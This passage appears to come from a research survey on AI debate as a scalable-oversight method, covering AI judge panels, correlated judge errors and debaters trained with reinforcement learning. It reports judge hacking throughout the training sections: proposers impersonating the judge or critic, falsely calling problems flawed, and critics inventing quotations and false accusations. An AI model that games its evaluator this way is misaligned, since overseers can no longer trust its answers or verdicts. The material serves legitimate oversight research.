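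Panels that mixed models did better than panels of identical judges. The mixed panels used five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each judge also had a persona with random traits such as religion and political party. In mixed panels of seven, the share of judges with the right answer rose from 58.3% to 64.3% during the discussion (p = 0.006), while in identical panels it fell by about 3 points. Among mixed-panel judges in the minority, 28% of those who were wrong switched to the right answer and 11% of those who were right gave it up, reversing the pattern in identical panels.

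The gain is smaller when measured from the start. Mixed panels of seven started at 61.3% and lost 3 points while reading the debate, but finished 3 points above where they started. The experiment also cannot show which kind of variety helped, because the models and the personas changed together. The gain may also have come from some models with a false belief telling the others what they really knew, since such models followed the false belief least closely in mixed panels. Carro and colleagues did not test voting in mixed panels, which would have shown whether the discussion was needed.

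### How often AI judges make the same mistake

Yang and colleagues measured the correlation that the voting formula depends on. Their AI judges picked the better of two answers to a prompt, without a debate. Each model judged the same question several times, with enough randomness for its verdict to vary. On LLMBar, a set of 419 comparisons designed to mislead judges, the correlation of errors between runs was 0.94 to 0.97 for Alibaba's Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for models from the Chinese company MiniMax.

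Treating the runs as independent gave predictions that were typically wrong by 8 to 9 percentage points. The formula with ρ was never wrong by as much as 2 points. Repeated votes from one model are therefore close to a single vote. By a standard approximation, K votes with correlation ρ are worth

K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Five votes at 0.95 are worth 1.04, and at 0.7 they are worth 1.3. The judge's eight votes per answer in Kenton and colleagues' 2026 training runs gave the debaters a finer-grained reward, but they were not eight separate opinions.

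Yang and colleagues also tried panels that mixed several families of model, but with the same prompt the models' errors were still not independent, and the panels did worse than independent judges would have done. Adding a person might help, since in Shi and colleagues' data people's errors were less correlated with a model's (about 0.4) than two models' errors were with each other (about 0.6). According to the table of panel accuracies, that difference would raise the accuracy of a panel of three only from 70.8% to 72.2%, and the person would have to be about as accurate as the models.

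*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested panels on a much larger scale. Sixteen small open models judged whether answers to questions in mathematics, science and general reasoning were correct, and each gave 64,824 verdicts. The best single judge, Microsoft's Phi-4, was right 89.55% of the time. The ten possible panels of three drawn from the five best judges scored between 88.82% and 89.61%, so the best panel beat Phi-4 by 0.06 points, well within the margin of error. If that panel's members had made independent mistakes, it would have been right about 97% of the time.

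Discussion made these judges worse too. Laddha and colleagues had three judges give a verdict, then criticise each other's reasoning and revise their own for up to five rounds. Every panel did worse than its strongest member alone. The smallest gap was 0.7 points, and the gap for the best panel that combined different models was 3.3 points. The researchers suggest that a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" gives judges little to discuss, so a confident mistake can spread to a judge who was right.

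These panels test diversity only weakly, because all five of the top judges belonged to the Phi-4 and Qwen3 families. The judges also saw the correct answer to each question, so they mainly had to compare two answers. An automatic checker decided which answers were right, and it can misread a number written in an unusual way, so some of the judges' shared errors may have been the checker's mistakes. A debate judge has no reference answer, so a weak model's verdict depends much more on what it knows. Models that learned from similar text could then share more errors, or they could differ more.

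### The case for a diverse jury

The main reason to use several judges in a debate is to protect against a dishonest debater who steers the dispute to a question that one judge gets wrong. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), includes finding ways to limit systematic error in human judgments as one of its research problems. According to Carro and colleagues, a 2026 paper on judge hacking by Voudouris, Witte and Akata makes the theoretical case for a jury. If jurors have different blind spots, a debater who exploits one juror's blind spot will fail to convince the rest.

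Suppose the charity's ledger has a million receipts and the judge always misreads the same 1% of them. A dishonest debater then has 10,000 receipts to exploit. With three judges who each misread an independently random 1%, the majority misreads only about 300. With seven, the majority misreads 0.3 on average, so there will usually be none to exploit.

Now suppose that the judges share a misconception that makes them all misread the same 1,000 receipts. The jury of seven is right about a random receipt 99.9% of the time, which would look excellent in a test. But a debater who knew about the misconception could win every dispute it managed to steer to those receipts, however many judges there were.

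In Irving's approach, the debate has to tolerate a fraction ε of wrong human answers, whereas a jury is meant to reduce ε. The two could work together, since a jury might reduce errors enough to make a protocol that tolerates only a few of them more useful.

The experiments give the proposal partial support at best. Carro and colleagues relate their results to four questions that Voudouris, Witte and Akata left open: whether to weight votes by confidence, how much diversity matters, whether jurors should talk to each other, and whether to combine people with models. Weighting by confidence gave the highest accuracy among people, by a margin of two groups. It is riskier with AI judges, because models with a false belief were less confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, so the weights would favour the wrong side. The results show most clearly that discussion does not make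 identical AI judges more accurate and can make them less so. Discussion helped mixed panels in one experiment, though the source of their variety is uncertain. People did not benefit significantly more from discussion that included models than from talking among themselves.

None of these experiments tested the protection that the theory predicts against a debater who learns a juror's weaknesses and steers the debate towards them. Voudouris, Witte and Akata consider this protection crucial. Carro and colleagues' debaters defended statements that the researchers had assigned, and had no opportunity to learn or exploit a juror's weaknesses. A panel's score on ordinary questions, or a correlation measured on them, can't show whether the protection works. A test would need debaters who try to find the claims that most of the jurors get wrong, and a count of how often they succeed.

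## What happens when debaters are trained to win over an AI judge?

The protection a jury might offer depends on what debaters do once they can learn from its verdicts. A debater trained with reinforcement learning argues thousands of cases before the same judge and can learn what wins.

### The training loop

In the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a single model learns both roles. A round of training works as follows:

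1. The model writes a solution as proposer and then a critique of it as critic. In each role it also reasons privately, in text that neither the opponent nor the judge can see.
2. The training program picks one of these turns at random, has the model write several alternative versions of it, and plays each version through to the end of the debate.
3. The frozen judge votes on each debate, and each role's reward is its share of the votes.
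4. The program adjusts the model so that the versions with higher rewards become more likely.

The two rewards always sum to one, so apart from penalties for breaking length and format rules, one role can gain only at the other's expense. The researchers use the correct answers only to measure the results, not to compute the rewards.

The trained model will answer without debating, so the critic's only purpose is to make the reward more accurate. Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty. On this view, the critic is even allowed to lie, as long as the proposer learns to give correct answers.

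### Why small errors grow

Suppose a problem is too hard for the proposer, so all its answers are wrong, and the judge rejects 98% of them. A single answer has only a 2% chance of being accepted, but if the proposer writes 50, the chance that the judge accepts at least one is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If training favours the answer the judge rates highest, it then rewards whatever persuaded the judge, such as a confident claim to have checked the result.

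Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, gives a formula for the damage. Let a be the share of answers that are correct, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and m the share of correct answers that it rejects. Then

share accepted − share correct = (1 − a)f − am

Training can push f towards 1, so the difference can grow to almost 1 − a. False approval can therefore reach almost 80 percentage points for a model that is right 20% of the time, but at most 10 for one that is right 90% of the time.

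Tricks that fool the judge may also transfer to new problems more easily than skills do. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model with rewards from an automatic answer checker, its reward was much higher on the training problems than on new ones. When the rewards came from the judge, the gap was much smaller. They suggest that a judge's weakness is similar on every question, while a mathematical skill helps with only some. If so, a model could learn a trick from a few problems where the judge is easy to fool and then use it everywhere.

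### An early gain, mostly from hearing both sides

A 2023 attempt to train debaters produced no significant gain in judge accuracy. The 4-point gain that Arnesen and colleagues reported in 2024 was therefore the first sign that training debaters to win could help a judge. Their debaters' average win rate against other versions of the same model rose from 31% to 67%. Consultants trained in a similar way also became more persuasive, but their training did not make the judge more accurate.

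Debaters and consultants developed different habits during training. By the end, debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than before. Consultants quoted less, and 98% of the quotations in their second speech had already appeared in their first. Debaters who did well with the judge they had trained against also did well with GPT-4o, which was not used in training (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned what persuades one particular model.

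The experiment found little sign that debaters helped the judge by refuting each other. The judge was right 68% of the time with a single consultant and 72% when the researchers averaged its verdicts on two consultants, one for each answer. It was right 75% of the time when it read both consultants side by side, and 77% with a debate. So replies between the debaters added at most two points, and debates with one turn, in which nobody could reply, worked just as well as debates with two. The debaters had to defend assigned answers, so the experiment could not show whether training improves the answers.

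### A judge that stayed accurate

Kenton and colleagues let the proposer choose its own answer and measured how often that answer was right. The debaters were copies of a model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult school competition. The judge alone solved about 66% of them, slightly more than the proposer did before training, but the proposer soon surpassed the judge once training began.

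The table adds the number of runs, the uncertainty and the later course of training to the peak accuracies given earlier.

| Source of reward | Runs | Peak accuracy on new problems | Lower end of 95% interval | After the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone (RLAIF) | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% | Accuracy fell while reward kept rising |
| Judge with a critic (debate) | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
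| Answer checker | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% | Accuracy levelled off |

Under RLAIF, the Matthews correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth fell steadily. The proposer had learned to insert comments into its solutions that were written as if by the judge or the critic. About 90% of its answers contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. It also used authoritative language and claimed that some problems were flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

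Under debate, the judge's correlation with the truth held steady for much longer. Late in training, the proposer showed none of this impersonation, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes called a problem flawed. The critic learned to point out skipped steps and unjustified claims, which often convinced the judge. It also learned to quibble about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, but this rarely won a majority of the votes.

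Debate's steadiness matters more than its two-point lead at the peak. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.9%, but they warn that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent. They also needed the answer key to find each peak. A developer without a key could not tell when to stop an RLAIF run and would lose accuracy by continuing too long.

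Some of the steadiness may come from slower training. The debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. But if the training were only slow, the models should still have been improving at the end. The researchers checked for improvement by pairing each version of the proposer with slightly earlier and later critics, and vice versa. The critic improved consistently for about the first quarter of the run and the proposer for about the first 40%. After that, neither showed a clear trend.

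Training for reward also overrode instructions. One version of the critic's prompt included an instruction to confirm correct solutions, and at first the critic often did. Late in training, it rarely accepted a solution as correct, whichever prompt it had. In another test, the researchers told the proposer to give wrong answers. One early solution included the words "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". The instruction lost its effect over training, and the proposer reached about the same peak accuracy as usual. This is a mild test, since an instruction in a prompt is probably easier to override than a habit from earlier training.

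### A weaker judge and one more reply

Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve a problem on its own. The RLAIF proposer then fooled it much sooner. A critique slowed the decline in accuracy, and a rebuttal from the proposer slowed it further. With the rebuttal, training with the weakened judge produced a proposer almost as accurate as the one from ordinary debates with the standard judge. The rebuttal made no difference with the standard judge, where accuracy was already stable.

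The arguments were less encouraging. In front of the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations, falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and wrote its accusations in bold and capital letters. When the proposer was allowed a rebuttal, it answered in the same style and attacked the critic. Even so, the judge focused more on the mathematics when it saw the rebuttal, and its verdicts improved.

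### Limits on the critic

All the successful debate runs limited the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critiques grew longer until the critic won almost every debate, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues give two reasons. The judge tended to favour long critiques, and the critic could adapt its attack to the proposer's solution, whereas the proposer had to write a solution that would survive any attack.

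Kenton and colleagues expect debate training with current models to end in judge hacking unless the rules restrict the players, for example by limiting the length of their arguments. But 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle error, and that limit did not remove the problem entirely. Under it, the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debates, though the proposer's accuracy remained stable.

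Another way to improve the critic would be to reward it for leading the judge to the correct verdict. Kenton and colleagues tested this by freezing the proposer and using the answer key to train only the critic. The critic improved only slowly under this reward, although it learned to assess solutions well when rewarded for saying correctly whether they were right. Its ability to recognise errors was therefore not the obstacle. The judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or too reluctant to change its mind.

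Unlike the critic's usual task, this one includes persuading the judge to accept a correct solution. But it exposes a limit on debate as a whole, because a critic will tend to bluff if it gains little by being truthful and a good deal by bluffing.

*RLAC* (2025) removes this temptation by using an external validator, rather than the judge's general impression, to settle whether the critic is right. The critic names one specific requirement that the answer probably fails to meet, and the validator checks whether it fails, so a false criticism earns no reward. The method suits tasks where the critic can reduce a complaint to something a validator can check.

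### Better answers from a worse judge

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a similar experiment that Wells, Velja, Feng and Pfau reported in 2026. Its debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B working on the harder problems in MATH, an older collection of competition questions. The main judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model from Meta. The critic spoke once in one version, while in another the proposer replied and the critic then spoke again.

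The proposer's accuracy rose under both versions, ending between that of a model trained with the judge alone and that of a model trained on correct answers. With a stronger judge, a copy of the debaters' own model, all the methods did about equally well. That judge could tell right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly from the start, so a critic could help it very little.

However, the weaker judge's verdicts got worse. After about 50 steps of training in the longer version, it began to reject many more correct answers. The critic had learned to call every solution incomplete or inadequate in harsh, emotional terms. Sometimes it agreed with the proposer in its first speech, then denounced the same solution in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply. The stronger judge also began to reject more correct answers, but more slowly.

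Answers can improve even under a judge that rejects most correct ones, because training depends on differences in reward. Suppose the judge accepts 10% of correct answers and 2% of wrong ones. If 70 of 100 answers are correct, it accepts 7 correct answers and at most one wrong one, so only about 36 of its 100 verdicts are right. A correct answer still earns five times as much reward as a wrong one on average, so the proposer keeps learning to be correct. If the critic became so persuasive that the judge rejected everything, correct and wrong answers would earn the same reward and the proposer would learn nothing.

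The evidence for the improvement is weak because it comes from runs with a single random seed and because Wells and colleagues had put more work into the debate prompts than into the judge-only baseline prompts. They think the false attacks may be the more important finding, and they attribute them to the rules of the game. The critic always gains by getting an answer rejected, faces no penalty for a false charge, and speaks last.

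### Adding a critic without training it

Full training runs are expensive and hard to take apart. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment replaced training with selection. A model wrote 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, and the judge scored the results. Choosing the highest-scoring solution from a sample of ten stands in for training the proposer, and choosing the most damaging of ten critiques stands in for training the critic. If J(s, c) is the judge's score for solution s after critique c, the ideal proposer looks for

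max over s of (min over c of J(s, c))

that is, the solution that does best against its most damaging critique. Because the researchers could apply selection to either side separately, they could ask whether the critic needs to improve at all.

The experiments used 28 questions in programming, grid puzzles and formal proofs in the language Lean. The main debater was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the main judge was the open model Qwen3.6-35B, which gave a one-word verdict. On the programming questions, choosing the solution most likely to win over the judge raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. When a critic was added, accuracy rose instead. The critic also reduced judge hacking on the proofs. On the puzzles, choosing solutions this way raised accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic.

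Choosing the most damaging critique instead of an ordinary one made almost no difference to accuracy on programs, puzzles or proofs. Adding a rebuttal improved accuracy on programs and puzzles but lowered it on proofs. Extra text alone doesn't explain the benefit on programs and puzzles, since debate also beat a proposer with a larger thinking budget there. On proofs, the larger budget worked better than debate.

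A critique can persuade the judge even when its reasoning is wrong, as one programming problem shows. The task was to find the average number of steps a random walk needs to visit every point in a network with N arms of M points each. The proposer's formula, NM(NM + N − 1), matched the example in the problem. For two arms of one point each, the formula gives 6. One critique also calculated the answer as 6 but called the match accidental, and the judge put the proposer's chance of being right at 59%. Another calculated it as 4 and said the formula was wrong, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The correct value is 5, because the walk takes one step to reach the first point and then an average of four more to reach the other. The second critique was right that the program was faulty, but its arithmetic was also wrong.

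Arcadia Alignment calls the result on improving the critic inconclusive. On some questions the ordinary critic had already brought accuracy close to its limit, and selecting from a finite set of critiques adds noise that could hide a small benefit. In a follow-up analysis, using more critiques helped a good deal, mostly because averaging the judge's scores over them made the scores more reliable. Selecting the harshest critique added little, except on programming questions with a rebuttal.

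### Why the results differ

| | Kenton and colleagues (2026) | Wells and colleagues | Arcadia Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | Selection without training |
| Main judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with reasoning | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.6-35B, one-word verdict |
| Critic's space per turn | At most 150 words | At most 768 tokens (word fragments) | One to three paragraphs |
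| Last word | Critic, or proposer after a rebuttal | Critic | Critic, or proposer after a rebuttal |
| Proposer's accuracy | Rose, then held steady | Rose | Usually rose when a critic was added |
| Optimising the critic | Apparently necessary | Led to false attacks | No clear effect |

The three experiments differ in too many ways for anyone to isolate a single cause, but some explanations fit the evidence better than others.

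One is saturation, meaning that the models had little left to learn about the task. According to Kenton and colleagues, the debaters in Wells and colleagues' experiment could already solve most of the MATH problems and judge the solutions, and the researchers made room for improvement by restricting the length of the debaters' reasoning. A critic with nothing more to learn about finding errors can still learn to persuade. Saturation also limits how often a critic can win honestly. If the proposer is right 95% of the time, an honest critic can win at most 5% of debates, and a critic can win more only by getting correct answers rejected. If the proposer is right 73% of the time, roughly the level in the Gemini experiment, an honest critic can win 27%. Arcadia Alignment mostly used questions that its proposer got wrong at least 40% of the time, so its critics usually had a real error to find.

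Model size could matter for the debaters or the judge. Guan and Hou's debaters had at most 8 billion parameters and learned little, while the debaters in the larger experiments clearly learned to win. The judge's ability to check accusations seems to matter more for the critic's behaviour. When Kenton and colleagues kept the same debaters but used a weaker judge, the critic began to invent quotations, much as Wells and colleagues' critic made baseless accusations when Llama 3.1 8B was the judge.

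Speaking last helps the critic, but that cannot by itself explain the difference, because the critic also spoke last in the standard Gemini debates and that judge stayed accurate. Letting the proposer speak last helped the weakened judge, though the rebuttal changed the content of the debate as well as the order.

The word limit has the most direct support, because Kenton and colleagues saw debates fail without it and succeed with it. Wells and colleagues' critic could write several times as much, yet their proposer kept improving. In the unrestricted Gemini runs, accuracy collapsed. Llama 3.1 8B may still have accepted correct answers somewhat more often than wrong ones, while the critic in the Gemini runs won almost every debate and left the proposer with little to learn from.

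The experiments also give conflicting results on whether to train the critic. In preliminary runs with Gemini, Kenton and colleagues found that a frozen critic did no better than RLAIF, and concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer. Arcadia Alignment found that a frozen critic gave most of the benefit, but its experiment selected among 50 solutions to one question. Selection of this kind cannot teach a proposer a habit that works on thousands of questions, so it may underestimate how easily a proposer learns to get past a frozen critic. Kenton and colleagues tested frozen critics only as a side experiment, so neither result settles the question.

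### The judge's strength or its lead

Kenton and colleagues describe judge hacking as worst when the judge is weaker than the model in training. Their test with a weakened judge fits this description, but weakening a judge changes both its accuracy and the gap in ability between it and the proposer. A developer needs to know which matters. A good judge could keep supervising stronger and stronger models if its own accuracy is decisive, but it has to improve as fast as the models do if the gap is decisive.

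In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tried to separate the two. Wang trained two Qwen models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on grade-school word problems against eight frozen judges, in 12 pairings and without a critic. Before training, Wang measured each judge's AUC, the probability that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Wang defined the judge's lead as its AUC minus the model's accuracy, both on the log-odds scale. During training, Wang tracked the "fooled fraction", which is 0 if the judge accepts no more wrong answers than at the start and 1 if it accepts them all.

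One comparison, chosen in advance, pairs a weaker judge that has a large lead with a stronger judge that has a smaller one.

| | 0.5-billion model, 3-billion judge | 1.5-billion model, 7-billion judge |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's lead | 2.40 | 1.49 |
| Judge's AUC | 0.844 | 0.873 |
| Steps until the fooled fraction reached one half | 26 | 90 |
| Fooled fraction late in training | 0.82 | 0.41 |

The model fooled the judge in the left column about 3.5 times sooner, even though the lead was larger in that pairing. A second pair of pairings showed the same pattern. Across all 12 pairings, judges with a higher AUC had a lower final fooled fraction (a rank correlation of −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation between the fooled fraction and the lead was weaker and might be zero.

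This favours the judge's own strength as the explanation, but Wang could not formally separate the explanations because the lead is calculated partly from the AUC and only two models were trained. More importantly, only one judge was smaller than the model it judged, and it solved the problems about as well as that model did. The experiment therefore hardly tested the main concern of scalable oversight, which is a judge less capable than the model it judges.

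A judge's size poorly predicted how easily it was fooled. Late in training against the 0.5-billion-parameter model, three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each from a different developer, had fooled fractions of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85. The successful wrong answers mostly looked like ordinary solutions. For example, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted a solution that added 5, 8 and 28 pictures and got 31 instead of 41. No pairing raised accuracy on new problems by more than 4 points, while training on correct answers raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4.

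Zhou studied the case with no gap, where the model in training is also the judge. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered word problems, judged its own answers, and trained on those it accepted. The share it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, but its accuracy stayed at about 20%. A control that used correct answers in place of the judge's verdicts showed no such inflation.

A clearly stronger judge was also fooled more often after the training. Another Qwen3 model, which had 14 billion parameters and was not used in the training, accepted 57% of the smaller model's wrong answers before the training and 77% afterwards. Zhou then trained the smaller model against a jury of three judges from different developers, rewarding only answers that all three accepted. The share of wrong answers that passed all three rose from 41% to 73%. The judges evidently shared a weakness that the model learned to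 exploit. The model had no opponent, however, so the result does not show how a jury would fare in a debate.

Changing the judge's procedure helped. When Zhou told the judge to recompute the solution and reject it if uncertain, it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the proposed one, it accepted 1.2%. Both tests used the same model, so its strength and lead were unchanged. It could solve 93% of these problems on its own, but seeing a plausible solution first had kept it from using that ability.

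The hacking was severe partly because of the set-up. Zhou had suppressed the model's reasoning to keep its accuracy low, so there were many wrong answers that training could make convincing. With normal reasoning, the gap between acceptance and accuracy after training was only about 9 points in one test, as expected from the formula. When the experiment was repeated with Google's Gemma 3 model, training fooled the judge in three of five runs.

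Having the judge commit to its own answer first also works only if the judge can solve the problem. Zhou tested this on programming tasks, without any training, by selecting the program that a judge rated best out of 16. For a judge with 8 billion parameters, committing first cut the difference between its approval rate and the true pass rate from 38 points to 23. For a judge with 1.7 billion parameters, whose own programs were mostly wrong, the difference grew from 59 points to 64. A judge that accepts only answers matching its own will reject correct answers to problems it cannot solve, so the proposer has no incentive to learn to solve them. On those problems, the judge needs a critic to find the errors, as in a debate.

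## How should scarce human labels be used to train and check an AI judge?

People could correct the errors that debaters learn to exploit, but only in the debates they have time to read. Suppose a training run produces 100,000 debates and the developer can pay for 1,000 human verdicts, at about ten minutes and $2.70 each, or 167 hours of work in total. The table shows what people could do in that time, assuming they rate single answers at the pace of Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers, who checked about 25 sentences an hour.

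| Use of 167 hours | What the developer gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rate answers directly | About 4,200 ratings of short answers | People approve answers that only look right |
| Judge debates | Verdicts on 1% of the run | Something else must judge the other 99% |
| Train an AI judge on those verdicts | A judge for the whole run | It copies people's errors and meets tactics it has never seen |
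| Audit an AI judge on a random sample | An estimate of how often it agrees with people | Rare tricks, and errors that people share with the judge, go unnoticed |
| Judge only the debates where the AI judge is unsure | Human verdicts where the AI judge is weakest | Its confident errors never reach a person |

The developer also has to choose between more verdicts and more reliable ones. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, a majority vote of five or six raters was right 5.5 percentage points more often than a single rater. A budget that buys one verdict on each of 1,000 debates would buy five or six on each of about 180. Random errors may average out over a long training run, which favours more debates. But Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) prove in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that a few wrong verdicts can cause a large error in what a model learns. They also describe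 cases where judging an adversarial debate is not the learner's best use of the judge.

### Training a judge on human verdicts

Arnesen and colleagues trained GPT-4-Turbo to judge debates using people's verdicts. Before training, the judge was overconfident, and the probabilities it stated clustered near 0% or 100%. After training, it was more accurate and better calibrated on transcripts held back from training. To best estimate its confidence, they used the probability it assigned to each debater's name as its next word instead of the number it wrote.

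Arnesen and colleagues never updated the judge on the new debaters' speeches, and there are signs that some of the new speakers were unlike those in its training data. The judge ruled for the untrained consultant only 36% of the time, although consultants were right half the time. Arnesen and colleagues suspect this happened because the judge was trained on consultancies by people and GPT-4-Turbo, while the new consultant was a much smaller model. After training, the consultant won about half the time.

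### Why a trained judge goes out of date

A judge learns which features of an argument tend to go with the right answer. If honest debaters in the old transcripts quoted the story exactly and dishonest ones paraphrased it, the judge learns to favor exact quotations. A new debater then learns to win votes with any exact quotation, even one that has nothing to do with the question. The judge's training data has no examples of this tactic losing, so the judge keeps rewarding it.

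Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured a milder version of this problem. Their judges had to pick the right answer from a pair of answers to a difficult mathematics problem. Some pairs came from older models, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and others from newer models, which solved 42% to 50%. All nine judges trained on the older models' answers were less accurate on the newer ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Some of that drop may be because stronger models make subtler mistakes, but judges trained on the newer answers did better on them, by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

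Retraining had little effect on scores for the old material, where the new judges scored between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than the old ones. Developers could also update an old judge instead of training one from scratch. When Singh and colleagues continued training three of the old judges on newer answers, the leads held by judges trained from scratch on the newer answers fell from 7.0, 4.3 and 4.4 points to 3.3, 0 and 0.7 points. New labels should cover new questions too, since judges were up to 10 points less accurate on unseen questions than on new answers to questions from their training.

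The newer models in this experiment were better at mathematics, but nobody had trained them to fool the judges. Debate training rewards debaters for exploiting the current judge's mistakes, so a debate judge could go out of date faster.

### Retraining on the current debates

If people judge some of the new debates and the developer trains the judge on their verdicts, the irrelevant quotation stops winning. The debaters then have to find a better argument or another trick, and correcting the judge for another trick requires more labels. The developer therefore has to spread the 1,000 verdicts over the run instead of using them all at the start. Retraining also works only if people recognize the trick, because if it fools them too, training on their verdicts leads the judge to keep rewarding it.

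*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes an early attempt to train a judge and debaters together, using versions of Claude 2 for both. The debaters wrote one argument for each answer to a question about a hidden story, without seeing each other's work, and the judge learned from the correct answers. Over 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A second judge trained on the same questions without the arguments stayed at about 67%, so the first judge improved by learning to read arguments better rather than by learning to guess answers without them.

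The figures average over the same debaters at every stage, so the improvement came from training the judge. The trained judge also handled debaters of unequal skill better, though a skill gap still made its judgments considerably worse.

The Anthropic project planned to train the judge on several tasks with known answers, then freeze it and train the debaters on a new task. The new task would need no human labels, but the debaters could develop tactics that the frozen judge had not been trained on.

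Even retraining a judge on current debates can go wrong if the debater has already trained on the same questions. Its arguments about them may be unusually good, so the judge learns from arguments unlike those it meets later. *Beyond Risk Cues* (2026), which uses debate to detect scam videos, avoids this with cross-fitting. The researchers split the training videos in half, train a debater on each half, and have each debater write the debates about the half it did not train on. The judge learns from these debates, debates written by a teacher model, and some videos with no debate.

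### An opponent or a better judge?

A 2026 experiment compared two ways to limit judge hacking, retraining the judge and adding an opponent, in a new version of the 2018 pixel game. The judge, a small image classifier, saw only four of each image's 36 cells. In consultancy, one player named what the image showed, such as the digit 7, and chose all four cells. In debate, an opponent chose two of the four and tried to lower the judge's confidence in the first player's answer. The experiment used sets of images showing handwritten digits, clothes and photographs, along with an altered version of each set that simple classifiers could not recognise.

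The first judge was trained on randomly chosen cells, then frozen and matched with players who chose cells to win. The researchers varied the players' strength by quantilizing, which means ranking the options and picking at random from the best fraction, q. There are 58,905 ways to choose four cells out of 36. A consultant at full strength always shows the set that makes the judge most confident. At q = 1% it picks one of the best 589 sets, and at q = 100% it picks any set. Only the choice of cells is random, but the consultant still names the answer that the judge would rate highest, on average, over the sets it might show.

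Quantilizing limits the damage from rare options because it multiplies an option's ordinary probability by at most 1/q. If one set in 1,000 fools the judge, a consultant with q = 10% shows such a set at most 1% of the time, while a consultant at full strength might show one every time.

The table shows how often the first player named the right answer.

| Images | Random cells | Consultancy at full strength | Debate at full strength |
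|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| Digits, altered | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| Clothes | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% |
| Clothes, altered | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% |
| Photographs | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |
| Photographs, altered | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% |

As the consultant grew stronger, its answers got worse on all six sets of images. Debate stayed close to where it started, so at full strength it led the consultant by 5 to 23 points. But even at the best strength for each set, debate beat random play by at most 2.9 points. Random play amounts to averaging the judge's opinion over every possible set of cells. A classifier that saw the whole image was right 70% to almost 100% of the time, so there was plenty of room for an opponent to help more.

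The researchers concluded that the opponent acts mainly as a regularizer, meaning that it keeps optimization away from extremes. It disrupts the rare sets of cells that fool the judge, much as choosing cells at random would avoid them. It does not seem to add the reasoning power expected from the complexity theorems.

Their other judges trained on the cells that players chose in games against them, and learned the correct answer after every game. When these judges also knew which answer the first player had named, debate and consultancy did about equally well. On digits, consultancy reached 94.4% and the best debate 94.1%. On altered clothes, consultancy reached 75.5% and the best debate 76.2%. A smaller test on photographs gave 44.9% and 46.0%, a difference that could be chance. Debates in which the players took turns choosing one cell at a time did 5 to 10 points worse than consultancy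 on digits and altered clothes, and the researchers could not identify why.

The trained judges had learned to accept nearly every answer. This did not ruin accuracy, because they still rejected enough false answers to make the true one the player's best choice in most games.

The experiment supports training the judge, but it does not show that a good judge makes an opponent unnecessary. The judges learned from a correct label for every training image, which a developer with only 1,000 verdicts would not have. The players who faced trained judges searched at most 1,296 possible plays per image, whereas those who faced the frozen judge searched all of them, so part of the improvement may come from weaker opposition. Random cells are also informative about a picture, while random lines from a book rarely answer a question about the book. The players could not explain anything, though letting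 them attach a one-bit message to each cell made no clear difference. The researchers do not rule out that debate would win in other settings.

One failed training setup is a warning about what to label. Its judges learned only to say whether the named answer was right. With ten of the thirteen judges, the players' accuracy fell to chance, even though the judges' training error kept shrinking. Presumably, once most answers are wrong, a judge can do well by always saying "wrong", and the players then gain nothing by being right. The researchers advise training the judge to give a probability for every possible answer, but they do not know how to do this for open-ended questions.

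The other failure arose when both players could name an answer at the start. They often named the same one, so neither gained by revealing useful cells, and judges who saw only the cells were right 58% of the time. Making the opponent wait until all the cells were visible raised their accuracy to 88% in the simplest debates.

### Labels from a stronger judge

A developer who runs out of human labels could use a stronger model to produce more. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using gpt-oss-120b in place of human annotators. It scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and smaller Qwen3 judges learned to reproduce its scores. These judges then provided the rewards, without debate, for training three other models on requests such as writing an essay.

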